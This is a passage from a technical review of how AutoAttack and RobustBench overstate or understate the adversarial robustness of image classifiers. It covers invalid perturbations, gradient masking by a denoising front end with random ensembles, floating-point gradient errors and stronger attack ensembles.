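This number depends on the choice of formula. Another formula in the paper, which fits the lowest-quality data better, gives $E = 0.52$ and a ceiling of 86.8%. The first formula gives a ceiling of about 84% when the images come from one of the best generators in the study instead of a perfect one. All of these values come from extrapolating the fits far beyond any existing network, and they are accuracies under a PGD attack that usually leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

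Bartoldson and colleagues see the match between this ceiling and the human figure of 90.46% as support for both. The support is weak because the human figure comes from images made to fool one particular network, while $E$ covers every error that this kind of network and training cannot remove, including errors on unaltered images.

Invalid images also explain almost none of the gap between the best network and people. On the full test set, the best network scores 16.8 points below the human estimate. Without the invalid images, people reach 96.46% and the network 79.49%, a gap of 17.0 points. The human figure rises partly because the researchers removed images that people had failed on. They estimate that closing the gap through scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics cards.

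The problem is likely to grow as networks improve. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that look like noise, but Gaziv and colleagues (2023), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Invalid images will probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures near the top of the leaderboard than near the bottom.

Three raters from one research group are too few to establish what share of the images is invalid, and the group published an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence. Later support is anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the network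 had. Two selected images cannot show how often this happens, and Fort had co-designed the defence under attack.

Most of Fort's note concerns a simpler cause of invalid images. Another group's attack on the same defence ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the image by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The group acknowledged the mistake. Evaluators should check the distance from the original image before they blame the budget for invalid images.

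### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

The opposite error makes the score too high. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that it became a 5. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 is wrong, but AutoAttack's criterion would count the image as robust. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance.

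They produced such images automatically by taking an MNIST digit and searching for a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the original towards that image as far as the perturbation budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

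| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Automatic changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The networks with the highest robust accuracy did worst on these digits. The next table uses a budget of 0.3. Its last column is based on a small set, because it covers only digits that people gave a new label. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of another MNIST defence.

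| Network | Robust accuracy by the original labels | Agreement with people's new labels |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

If an image within $\epsilon$ of a 3 is really a 5, a classifier that answers "3" everywhere within $\epsilon$ counts as robust there but gets that image wrong. Neither a stronger attack nor a mathematical proof of robustness can reveal this error. Zhang and colleagues (2019) published a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

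A smaller budget reduces the problem, but no fixed budget suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, and the other has barely visible random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size. A classifier should change its label for the first but not for the second. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always separates these two kinds of change is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

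The MNIST budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these rates don't apply to CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that, on CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Wang and colleagues' test of dummy classes at 32/255 therefore probably included many images that no longer fitted their original label.

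At 8/255, adversarial training may encourage a network to keep its old answer when an image has changed enough that people would label it differently. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after only the ten-step attack used in training, and training teaches the network to call that picture a horse. How often this leads to wrong answers is unknown. Their human study covered only images that the network had failed on, so it could not find cases where the picture changed and the network kept its old answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies larger changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with these larger ones.

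### Errors that differ in severity

Even when the label is valid, AutoAttack counts every error equally, whether a cat is classified as a dog or as a lorry. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles. Under 20 steps of PGD, about 76% of an adversarially trained network's errors stayed within the right group, compared with about 47% for wrong classes picked at random. An ordinary attack succeeds with any error, so it may miss a more serious one that was also possible. Ma and colleagues therefore targeted each class outside the right group in turn.

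Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, tested whether severity changes the ranking of models. They used photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. Severity is 1 for confusing two species of the same genus, 2 for the same family, 3 for the same order, and so on. Their defence trains a network on broad groups first and on finer ones later. They compared three versions of this curriculum with ordinary adversarial training, attacking each model with 50 steps of PGD. The last column below gives the average severity over all images, counting correct answers as zero.

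| Training | Robust accuracy | Mean severity of errors | Mean severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 11.07% | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Curriculum with evenly spaced stages | 10.52% | 3.04 | 2.72 |
| Curriculum with a new last layer at each stage | 11.90% | 3.05 | 2.69 |
| Full curriculum | 12.15% | 3.01 | 2.64 |

The full curriculum is best on every measure, but the ranking of the others changes. The version with evenly spaced stages has the lowest robust accuracy, only half a point below ordinary adversarial training, but its errors are milder, so it ranks higher than that network when severity is taken into account. Jeanneret and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack that tries to push each image into a different order of species. Under this attack, the full curriculum still did better than ordinary adversarial training on both accuracy and severity at all three budgets.

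Larger reversals are possible between robust and ordinary networks. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) reports that an adversarially robust model's mistakes were considerably more severe than a standard model's, even on heavily altered images. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found that robust networks on CIFAR-10 are especially hard to push into predicting a distant class. These results are compatible because the first concerns the errors a network makes, while the second concerns how easily an attacker can cause a particular error. A robust network can make fewer serious errors in total even if they form a larger share of its mistakes.

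## A denoising front end that misleads gradient attacks

AutoAttack can give a wrong score even when its criterion is right. A deterministic classifier with valid labels and one output per class misclassifies an image exactly when the margin is negative, but the attacks still have to find a change to the image that makes the margin negative. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built classifiers on which most of AutoAttack's searches fail, although nearly every image has an adversarial example. They built them to document a weakness of automatic evaluation, not to propose a defence.

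### One epoch of training

Boytsov and colleagues take a trained classifier $h$ and put a small network $f$, called a front end, before it, so that the system computes $h(f(x))$. The front end is DnCNN, a published network for removing noise from photographs. A chain of convolutional layers, which combine each pixel with its neighbours, computes a correction $r(x)$. A skip connection carries the original image past these layers, so the output is

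$$f(x) = x + r(x).$$

If the correction is small, the image leaves the front end almost unchanged.

They then freeze the classifier and adversarially train only the front end. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is around one in a million, and training lasts for at most one pass through the data. Adversarial training on CIFAR typically needs dozens of passes, so this should hardly change the system. Clean accuracy did stay the same, but the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with 50 steps and five restarts, rose from 0% without the front end to 88% with it.

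The table gives accuracies in per cent for single models with a front end. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The last column shows accuracy under an attack that ignores the front end when it computes gradients.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Auto-PGD and FAB | Square Attack | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 ± 3 | 88 ± 4 | 75 ± 5 | 1 ± 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 ± 2 | 96 ± 2 | 85 ± 4 | 1 ± 2 | 0 ± 1 |
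| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 ± 5 | 65 ± 5 | 48 ± 6 | 2 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 ± 8 | 68 ± 9 | 28 ± 8 | 2 ± 3 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82 ± 8 | 79 ± 8 | 48 ± 9 | 21 ± 8 | 0 |

The budgets match RobustBench's. Boytsov and colleagues tested 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet. The ranges are 99% confidence intervals. The paper gives no interval where an attack succeeded on every image, but zero correct answers out of 500 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 1%.

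The full standard AutoAttack did show that the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is not robust, since its score cannot exceed the 1% accuracy that remains under Square Attack. An evaluator would have reported 75% only by running the gradient attacks alone.

Square Attack is a less reliable fallback on larger images. On the ImageNet ViT, it failed to break 21% of images with the front end and 18% without it. Without the front end, PGD broke every image. The front end hardly affects Square Attack, but it disables the gradient attacks that would otherwise have broken the remaining images.

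### Why this was unexpected

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) repeats Athalye and colleagues' list of the usual causes of masked gradients, and none of them obviously applies to DnCNN. All its operations are differentiable, the single model is deterministic, and designers use skip connections because they help gradients pass through deep networks. Boytsov and colleagues found only one earlier report of a fully differentiable convolutional network that became more resistant to PGD through its training, and that effect appeared only on MNIST and at low accuracy.

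They also checked for numerical faults by recording gradients during PGD on ResNet-152 classifiers with and without the front end, using 500 images per dataset. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. The front end did produce more extreme values, by one or two orders of magnitude. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a more familiar fault, gradients rounded to zero, in ordinary networks trained on voting data, where a modified DLR loss fixed it. A new loss is unlikely to fix attacks on the front end, because its gradients are neither zero nor missing.

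Boytsov and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but a one-dimensional example shows how a nearly unchanged image can come with a misleading gradient. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(5000x).$$

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level (1/255). But the slope is $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. PGD follows the sign of the slope, so it would often step the wrong way even though the function rises steadily on any scale that matters to the attack. Adversarial training could encourage such ripples, because it rewards any change to the front end that makes the training attack fail.

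If something like this is happening, the usual gradient checks would miss it. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a different defence, argues that its gradients are not masked, since their size is normal (the median is 1.67) and they agree with slopes measured by changing the image slightly and recomputing the loss. Agreement over a short enough distance shows only that the software computed the derivative correctly. The largest change in that test has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.01. Spread over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image, it shifts a typical value by less than a hundredth of a level. In the example above, a change that small would confirm the misleading slope, while a change of one level either way would give a slope between 0.8 and 1.2.

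### Going around the front end

Because $f(x) \approx x$, an attacker can treat the front end as if it were absent. Boytsov and colleagues did this in two ways, and both require the complete system to misclassify the final image.

The first is a form of BPDA, which approximates a troublesome layer only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues designed it for layers without a gradient and also for layers whose gradient is not useful, which is the case here. The ordinary gradient of the whole system is

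$$\nabla_x L = \big(I + J_r(x)\big)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(h(z), y)\,\Big|_{z = f(x)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_r$ contains the derivatives of the correction. The usual BPDA shortcut for a layer that changes little drops $J_r$. Boytsov and colleagues go one step further and compute the classifier's gradient at $x$ instead of $f(x)$, so the front end plays no part in choosing the direction. With ten steps and five restarts, a fifth of the steps that ordinary PGD took, this attack reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 91% to zero.

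The other method, a transfer attack, runs Auto-PGD entirely against the bare classifier and then submits the result to the complete system. The attacker needs no access to the front end and, if the classifier is a public network, no access to the deployed system until the final submission.

These attacks can also test whether a defence masks its gradients. If the true gradients are informative, an attack that approximates them should not do better than one that uses them directly. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this argument for a model that imitates eye movements, and ordinary PGD always did better than BPDA. The published comparison covers only two images, a panda and a frog, so it is weak evidence.

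*Keep It Real* applies the same test to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, built on a compression model called Hyperprior, held up well against attacks using gradients computed through the compressor but collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. For another, CRDR, the attack using true gradients was the strongest or a close second. At a budget of 16/255, however, BPDA was sometimes stronger, so a defence that passes the test at one budget may fail it at another.

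A failed bypass is weak evidence of robustness, because the approximation may be poor, as it was for DiffPure. The bypass suits DnCNN because the trained front end barely changes the image, and the unchanged clean accuracy is an easy first sign of that.

### Further evidence of masking

Boytsov and colleagues also tested larger perturbation budgets. At $\epsilon = 1$ an attacker can replace the image with any other, including a clear photograph of another class, so a working classifier's true robust accuracy is zero. As the budget grew, measured accuracy fell quickly for ordinary adversarially trained networks. It fell much more slowly for networks with a front end and was still above zero at $\epsilon = 1$, so the attack must have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

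They then compared PGD with a black-box version that estimates each gradient from differences in the loss. To save queries, it changes several pixels together and measures the combined effect. On three adversarially trained networks without front ends, tested on 2,000 images, this attack was weaker than ordinary PGD, as one would expect of an approximation. On the ResNet-18 with a front end, the order was reversed:

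| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 42 ± 2 | 53 ± 2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 53 ± 2 | 62 ± 2 |
| ResNet-101, adversarially trained | 52 ± 2 | 65 ± 2 |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 88 ± 4 | 5 ± 2 |

The estimated gradients had only ten steps and no extra restarts, against 50 steps and five restarts for ordinary PGD on the front-end model.

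### Random choice among three models

Since Square Attack was what exposed the single models, Boytsov and colleagues looked for a way to weaken it. They combined three models of the same design and let the system pick one at random for every prediction and every gradient. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| System | PGD | Square Attack | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 | 1 ± 0 | |
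| One network with front end | 88 ± 4 | 1 ± 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 2 ± 2 | 76 ± 5 | |
| Random choice of three networks, each with front end | 89 ± 4 | 74 ± 5 | 3 ± 2 |

The front end stops PGD, the random choice stops most of Square Attack, and the combination resists both. Against the full combination, Auto-PGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack left accuracy at 70 ± 6%, while the bypass left it at 3 ± 2%. Averaging gradients is unreliable when all three front ends mislead the attack.

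Square Attack's rule for accepting changes may explain why random choice is so effective against it. The attack keeps a change only if the margin falls below the lowest value recorded so far, but the old and new margins may come from different networks. Suppose the three networks give an image margins of 6, 5 and 3, and the attack has recorded the 3. A change that lowers every margin by 0.5 produces 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so the attack rejects it unless it draws the third network again. The search therefore favours changes that lower the weakest network's margin, and it stops as soon as that network misclassifies the image. If only that network is fooled, AutoAttack's final check has a two-in-three chance of drawing one that still answers correctly. Croce and Hein's averaged form of Square Attack should be less affected, but Boytsov and colleagues do not report using it.

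On ImageNet, without front ends, choosing at random among three networks barely changed accuracy under Square Attack. Accuracy was 2% for both a single ResNet-18 and a random choice among three, and the corresponding figures for the other designs also agreed to within a point. The three networks were probably copies of one public network, in which case choosing among them had no effect. When each had its own front end, accuracy under Square Attack was 48%.

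With the best choice of classifier, the combination kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet under Auto-PGD and Square Attack. The best RobustBench entries at the time, including those trained with extra data, scored 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. The front end adds almost no robustness, yet the combination scored as well as the leading defences, without their loss of clean accuracy.

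### A diverse ensemble as a control

PGD broke a random ensemble of three ordinary networks without averaging any gradients (the 2% in the third row above). This is evidence against explaining PGD's results here by a general weakness against random ensembles, though AutoAttack could still have that weakness. Boytsov and colleagues attribute PGD's success to the networks' shared design, which lets one altered image fool all three. It also fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that many randomised defences are not random enough to stop plain PGD.

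A harder test combined a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a ViT, all adversarially trained and none with a front end. It covered three training budgets and attacked 500 images at 8/255 for each.

| Training budget | Average of the three networks under PGD | Random choice under PGD | Random choice under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 ± 2 | 64 ± 6 | 29 ± 5 |
| 4/255 | 47 ± 2 | 67 ± 5 | 42 ± 6 |
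| 8/255 | 52 ± 3 | 64 ± 6 | 47 ± 6 |

There is a floor to how low the correct figure can be. Let $c_i(\delta)$ be 1 if network $i$ still classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_{\delta} \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i c_i(\delta) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i \min_{\delta} c_i(\delta),$$

because an attacker who must fool a random member with one change can do no better than one who may choose a different change for each. An ensemble's robust accuracy, averaged over its random choices, is therefore at least the average of its members' true robust accuracies. AutoAttack's scores are at or slightly below the members' average under PGD. They can be lower because PGD itself leaves the members' figures too high, and because AutoAttack also counts chance errors. Either way, AutoAttack left no sign of the false robustness that plain PGD reported.

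The diverse ensembles show that randomness alone need not defeat AutoAttack, but not that AutoAttack handles every random ensemble well. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that the usual PGD-based attacks fall short on such ensembles, and breaks the ensembles with an attack designed for them. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) argue more generally that evaluators often overestimate the robustness of randomised classifiers because they use unsuitable attacks. They cite a defence based on random image transformations that had impressive results on ImageNet until another group broke it three years later.

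### Adversarially trained classifiers behind the front end

The largest gap appeared when the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues trained such classifiers for three budgets, added front ends, and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Their gradient attacks were Auto-PGD and FAB for single models, and Auto-PGD with averaging for random ensembles.

| System and training budget | No attack | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks and Square | Transfer attack |
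|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 ± 4.3 | 15.2 ± 3.2 |
| Single, 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 ± 4.4 | 32.6 ± 4.1 |
| Single, 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 ± 4.3 | 43.6 ± 4.4 |
| Random choice of three, 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 ± 2.5 | 18.2 ± 3.6 |
| Random choice of three, 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 4.3 |
| Random choice of three, 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 ± 3.5 | 45.2 ± 4.4 |

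At the smallest training budget, the ensemble scored 90.8% under the automatic attacks and 18.2% under the transfer attack. Boytsov and colleagues describe their ranges as 99% intervals, but most have the width of 95% intervals for 500 images. The 99% intervals for these two scores would be about ±3.3 and ±4.4 points, so the discrepancy matters little for a difference of more than 70 points.

AutoAttack also ranked the three ensembles in the wrong order. The ensemble of classifiers trained with the smallest budget had the least real robustness but the highest score. On the single models, FAB broke no further images after Auto-PGD had finished, at any of the three training budgets.

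### The scores under the recommended settings

The single models in this table are the more serious problem for AutoAttack's standard version, which Croce and Hein recommend for deterministic classifiers. These models are deterministic and differentiable, and they break none of RobustBench's three rules. Yet all four attacks together left 41.0% accuracy where the transfer attack left 15.2%. The gap was 24 points at the middle training budget and 17 at the largest. The transfer attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so AutoAttack's true overestimate may be larger. An evaluator who followed the package's warnings would have had reason to look further, because Square Attack broke half of the test images after the gradient attacks had failed on them.

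The 90.8% is the ensemble's accuracy under the rand version of AutoAttack with Square Attack added, not under the standard set of four attacks, though Boytsov and colleagues call it "the full AutoAttack" in their 2025 revision. In *AutoAttack*, the notes that accompany the code, Croce and Hein (2020) recommend the rand version without Square Attack for classifiers with random components. Accuracy under that version would have been 92.4%, so the recommended test is slightly weaker on this ensemble than the one Boytsov and colleagues ran.

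RobustBench excludes randomised models, but people who run AutoAttack on their own may not notice that a model is random. For example, a PyTorch network accidentally left in training mode behaves much like a random ensemble, because dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, stays on. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss and say they had applied the package to randomised defences themselves without realising that it could fail.

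## Adversarially trained models: how much AutoAttack still overstates

Most RobustBench entries are ordinary adversarially trained networks. For these, AutoAttack's success criterion matches real errors, so the score is too high only when the search misses an adversarial example that exists. Stronger attacks usually lower the score by about a tenth of a percentage point.

### The gap to a proof and to stronger attacks

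Only a certificate can put an upper limit on how much AutoAttack overstates a model's robustness. The certified MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test, by Zhang and colleagues, has a proved robust accuracy of 93.32%. AutoAttack's estimate is 93.96%, so it wrongly counts at most 64 of the 10,000 test images as robust. Most leaderboard entries have no certificate, so a stronger attack can show only the minimum by which AutoAttack overstates their robustness.

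*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs a new attack on 105 RobustBench networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) runs 17 attacks on each of ten CIFAR-10 networks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255 and lists each network under the group that published it. "Best known" is the RobustBench figure that Pan and colleagues quote.

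| CIFAR-10 network | AutoAttack | Best known | Pan and colleagues' attack | 17 attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 73.71 | 73.71 | 73.59 | |
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | 71.07 | 71.07 | 70.99 | 71.00 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.69 | 70.69 | 70.56 | 70.56 |
| Bai and colleagues (2023), two networks mixed | 68.06 | 68.06 | 67.35 | 67.07 |
| Cui and colleagues (2023) | 67.73 | 67.73 | 67.55 | 67.57 |
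| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 66.58 | 66.56 | 66.51 | 66.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 65.88 | 65.87 | 65.74 | 65.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 59.64 | 59.64 | 59.12 | |

Of the 30 CIFAR-10 networks that Pan and colleagues list, 27 had robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.26 percentage points lower under their attack than under AutoAttack. The gap was larger for two others, at 0.52 points for the network by Zhang and colleagues and 0.71 for the mixed classifier. AutoAttack did slightly better on the remaining network. The median difference over all 30 was about 0.1 points, or ten test images.

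Both groups tested the same ten networks, and on nine of them their final figures differ by at most 0.08 points. The two searches were designed differently but broke almost the same number of images, which suggests that further gradient attacks would break few additional images on these networks. Both searches could still be missing the same adversarial examples.

### Rounding errors in the gradient

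Some misses come from floating-point errors. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, trace failures of the cross-entropy loss to the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest logits. A gap of around 100 makes the gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic, but they point out that this cannot explain every failure, because many gaps are smaller.

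With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The exact gradient lowers the true logit and raises the wrong one, each with a weight equal to that probability. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1, which makes the weight on the true logit zero, so the computed gradient only raises the wrong logit.

Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", rescales the logits before computing the cross-entropy:

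$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T = 1.$$

The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. While the classifier is still right, the part of the gradient that closes the gap is

$$c\,(1 - p_{(1)})\,\nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}), \qquad c = \frac{T}{\Delta},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the top class's probability after rescaling. If rounding adds an error of at most $r$, the relative error is at most $r$ divided by the size of this expression. The best $T$ therefore makes $c\,(1 - p_{(1)})$ as large as possible. A small $T$ makes $c$ small, while a large one pushes $p_{(1)}$ towards 1.

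Yu and Xu had chosen $T = 1$ by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best value separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, it satisfies

$$T^* = \frac{\Delta\, B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

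$B$ and $S$ depend on $T$, so the equation has to be solved numerically. The proof that there is only one maximum does not account for this dependence, although its conclusion holds for two classes. With two classes, $T^*$ is about 1.28, and the old value of 1 gives 97% of the largest possible gradient factor.

The experiments also show little gain from a better constant. Yu and colleagues recomputed $T^*$ before each of 100 PGD steps. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$, this never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.19 points compared with $T = 1$, and on two ImageNet networks the attack was slightly weaker. Replacing cross-entropy with the original MIFPE loss had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.45 to 3.18 points on 14 of the 15 networks and by 39 points on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, where the scale of the logits had already weakened cross-entropy attacks.

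With the new constant, the 100-step attack came within 0.36 points of the RobustBench figure on 14 of the 15 networks. The exception was a network by Ding and colleagues, which kept 47.05% accuracy under the attack, compared with 39.76% on RobustBench. On five MNIST networks, the attack fell short by 0.2 to 3.7 points. So better arithmetic does not make a single gradient attack a safe replacement for AutoAttack. It would also probably remove little of AutoAttack's own remaining error, since three of its four attacks do not depend on the scale of the logits.

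### The choice of wrong class

An attack can also follow an accurate gradient towards the wrong class. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted Auto-PGD on 19 CIFAR-10 networks and counted which classes the networks assigned to the altered images. On average, a network misclassified 725 cats, 243 of them as dogs, 164 as frogs and only 8 as cars. Dog may be the closest class for many cats, but if an image is easier to push into another class, an attack that moves towards "dog" can miss the error.

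Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to the outputs so the attack explores more directions. Jitter beat cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR on all 19 networks, with a median gain of 0.5 points over the best of the three. The largest gain was 13.8 points, on a network by Jin and Rinard whose logits are so close together that no class reaches a probability of 51%. Very small logits can therefore weaken an attack, as very large ones can, because the loss barely changes between steps.

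These gains are measured against single untargeted runs, and AutoAttack already tries nine target classes in turn. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, Jitter reduced accuracy to 60.08%, while AutoAttack had reduced it to 59.53%.

Xie and colleagues looked for a loss that combines both approaches. Cross-entropy spreads its upward push over all wrong classes, whereas the margin raises only the strongest rival, $t$. The sign-reversed margin is the sum of two cross-entropy terms:

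$$z_t - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_t.$$

The gradients of the two terms can differ greatly in size or direction, so that one term dominates the search. Xie and colleagues use the difference between the probabilities instead, which weights the two gradients:

$$\nabla_x (p_t - p_y) = p_y\, \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_t\, \nabla_x(\log p_t).$$

If the true class has a probability of 60% and the rival class 20%, the first term gets three times the weight of the second. When both are at 40%, the weights are equal. So the attack explores several wrong classes at first and concentrates on one as it nears the boundary.

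The loss helped most on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With the same PGD search, it lowered robust accuracy there by an average of 1.22 points more than the best older loss did. The complete Probability Margin Attack (PMA) takes 100 steps. The first 25 use only $p_t$ or only $-p_y$, so that neither term dominates, and the rest use $p_t - p_y$. PMA runs in 3% of AutoAttack's time and came within 0.4 points of its score on all 29 networks tested. PMA followed by targeted Auto-PGD takes a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave a lower score than AutoAttack on every network, by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

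### Ensembles chosen by a program

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a program that selects attacks automatically. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most new images per iteration. For example, it would add an attack that breaks 320 new images in 32 iterations (ten per iteration) before one that breaks 500 in 125 (four per iteration).

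Adding an attack never reduces the number of images the ensemble breaks, and an attack adds less the more images the ensemble already breaks. Liu and colleagues use these two properties to prove that the finished ensemble breaks at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the number of images broken by the best possible ensemble with the same candidates and total iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble. They built it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a network that ranked only 49th on the leaderboard, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. They built a second ensemble, for $\ell_2$ budgets, on another network.

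The two ensembles then ran unchanged on 45 leading defences and set a new lowest score for 29 of them. On the CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$, their scores were at most 0.46 points below AutoAttack's. On five ImageNet networks, the gaps ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points. Under $\ell_2$, 14 of the 15 scores were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, but the remaining score was 64.40%, compared with AutoAttack's 67.68%. That outlier needs an independent check.

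Liu and colleagues built an ensemble specifically for Rebuffi and colleagues' network, the leading one at the time, and report 46.3% robust accuracy. This is 20 points below AutoAttack's score, but it is probably a mistake, because the same network's robust accuracy was about 66.5% in both later searches in the table above.

### Relaxing the budget during the search

Pan and colleagues' attack lets the search leave the allowed region for a while. The constraint-relaxation attack targets a few likely wrong classes in turn, with up to 150 iterations for each, and halves its step size $\alpha$ every 30 iterations. Within each block of 30, the limits are:

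- $\epsilon + \alpha$ for the first ten iterations;
- $\epsilon - \alpha$ for a single iteration, two thirds of the way through;
- $\epsilon$ for the rest.

With a budget of eight levels, the first step size is four levels, so a colour value can move up to 12 levels from the original early in the first block. It later has to return to within four. After every step, the attack trims a copy of the image to the real budget and tests that copy, so every success it reports is valid.

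The attack found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 networks, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. This reduction matters because AutoAttack took 115 and 177 hours on one V100 graphics card for the top two CIFAR-10 networks of the time. Relaxation explains the lower accuracy but not the reduction in passes. On the top network, the attack left 73.71% robust accuracy without relaxation, the same as AutoAttack, and 73.59% with it. The attack needs fewer passes because it stops at the first misclassification, retries only images that are already close to being misclassified, and has no black-box search, though that omission would be a serious weakness on a network with masked gradients.

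Pan and colleagues also checked whether AutoAttack's misses were due to chance. On the network by Cui and colleagues, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. In 100 further runs with different random seeds, AutoAttack missed ten of these images every time and broke each of the other eight in 5% to 47% of runs. Most of the difference is therefore systematic, though a repeat run of AutoAttack can shift its score by a few images.

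### Comparisons at equal cost, and shorter versions of AutoAttack

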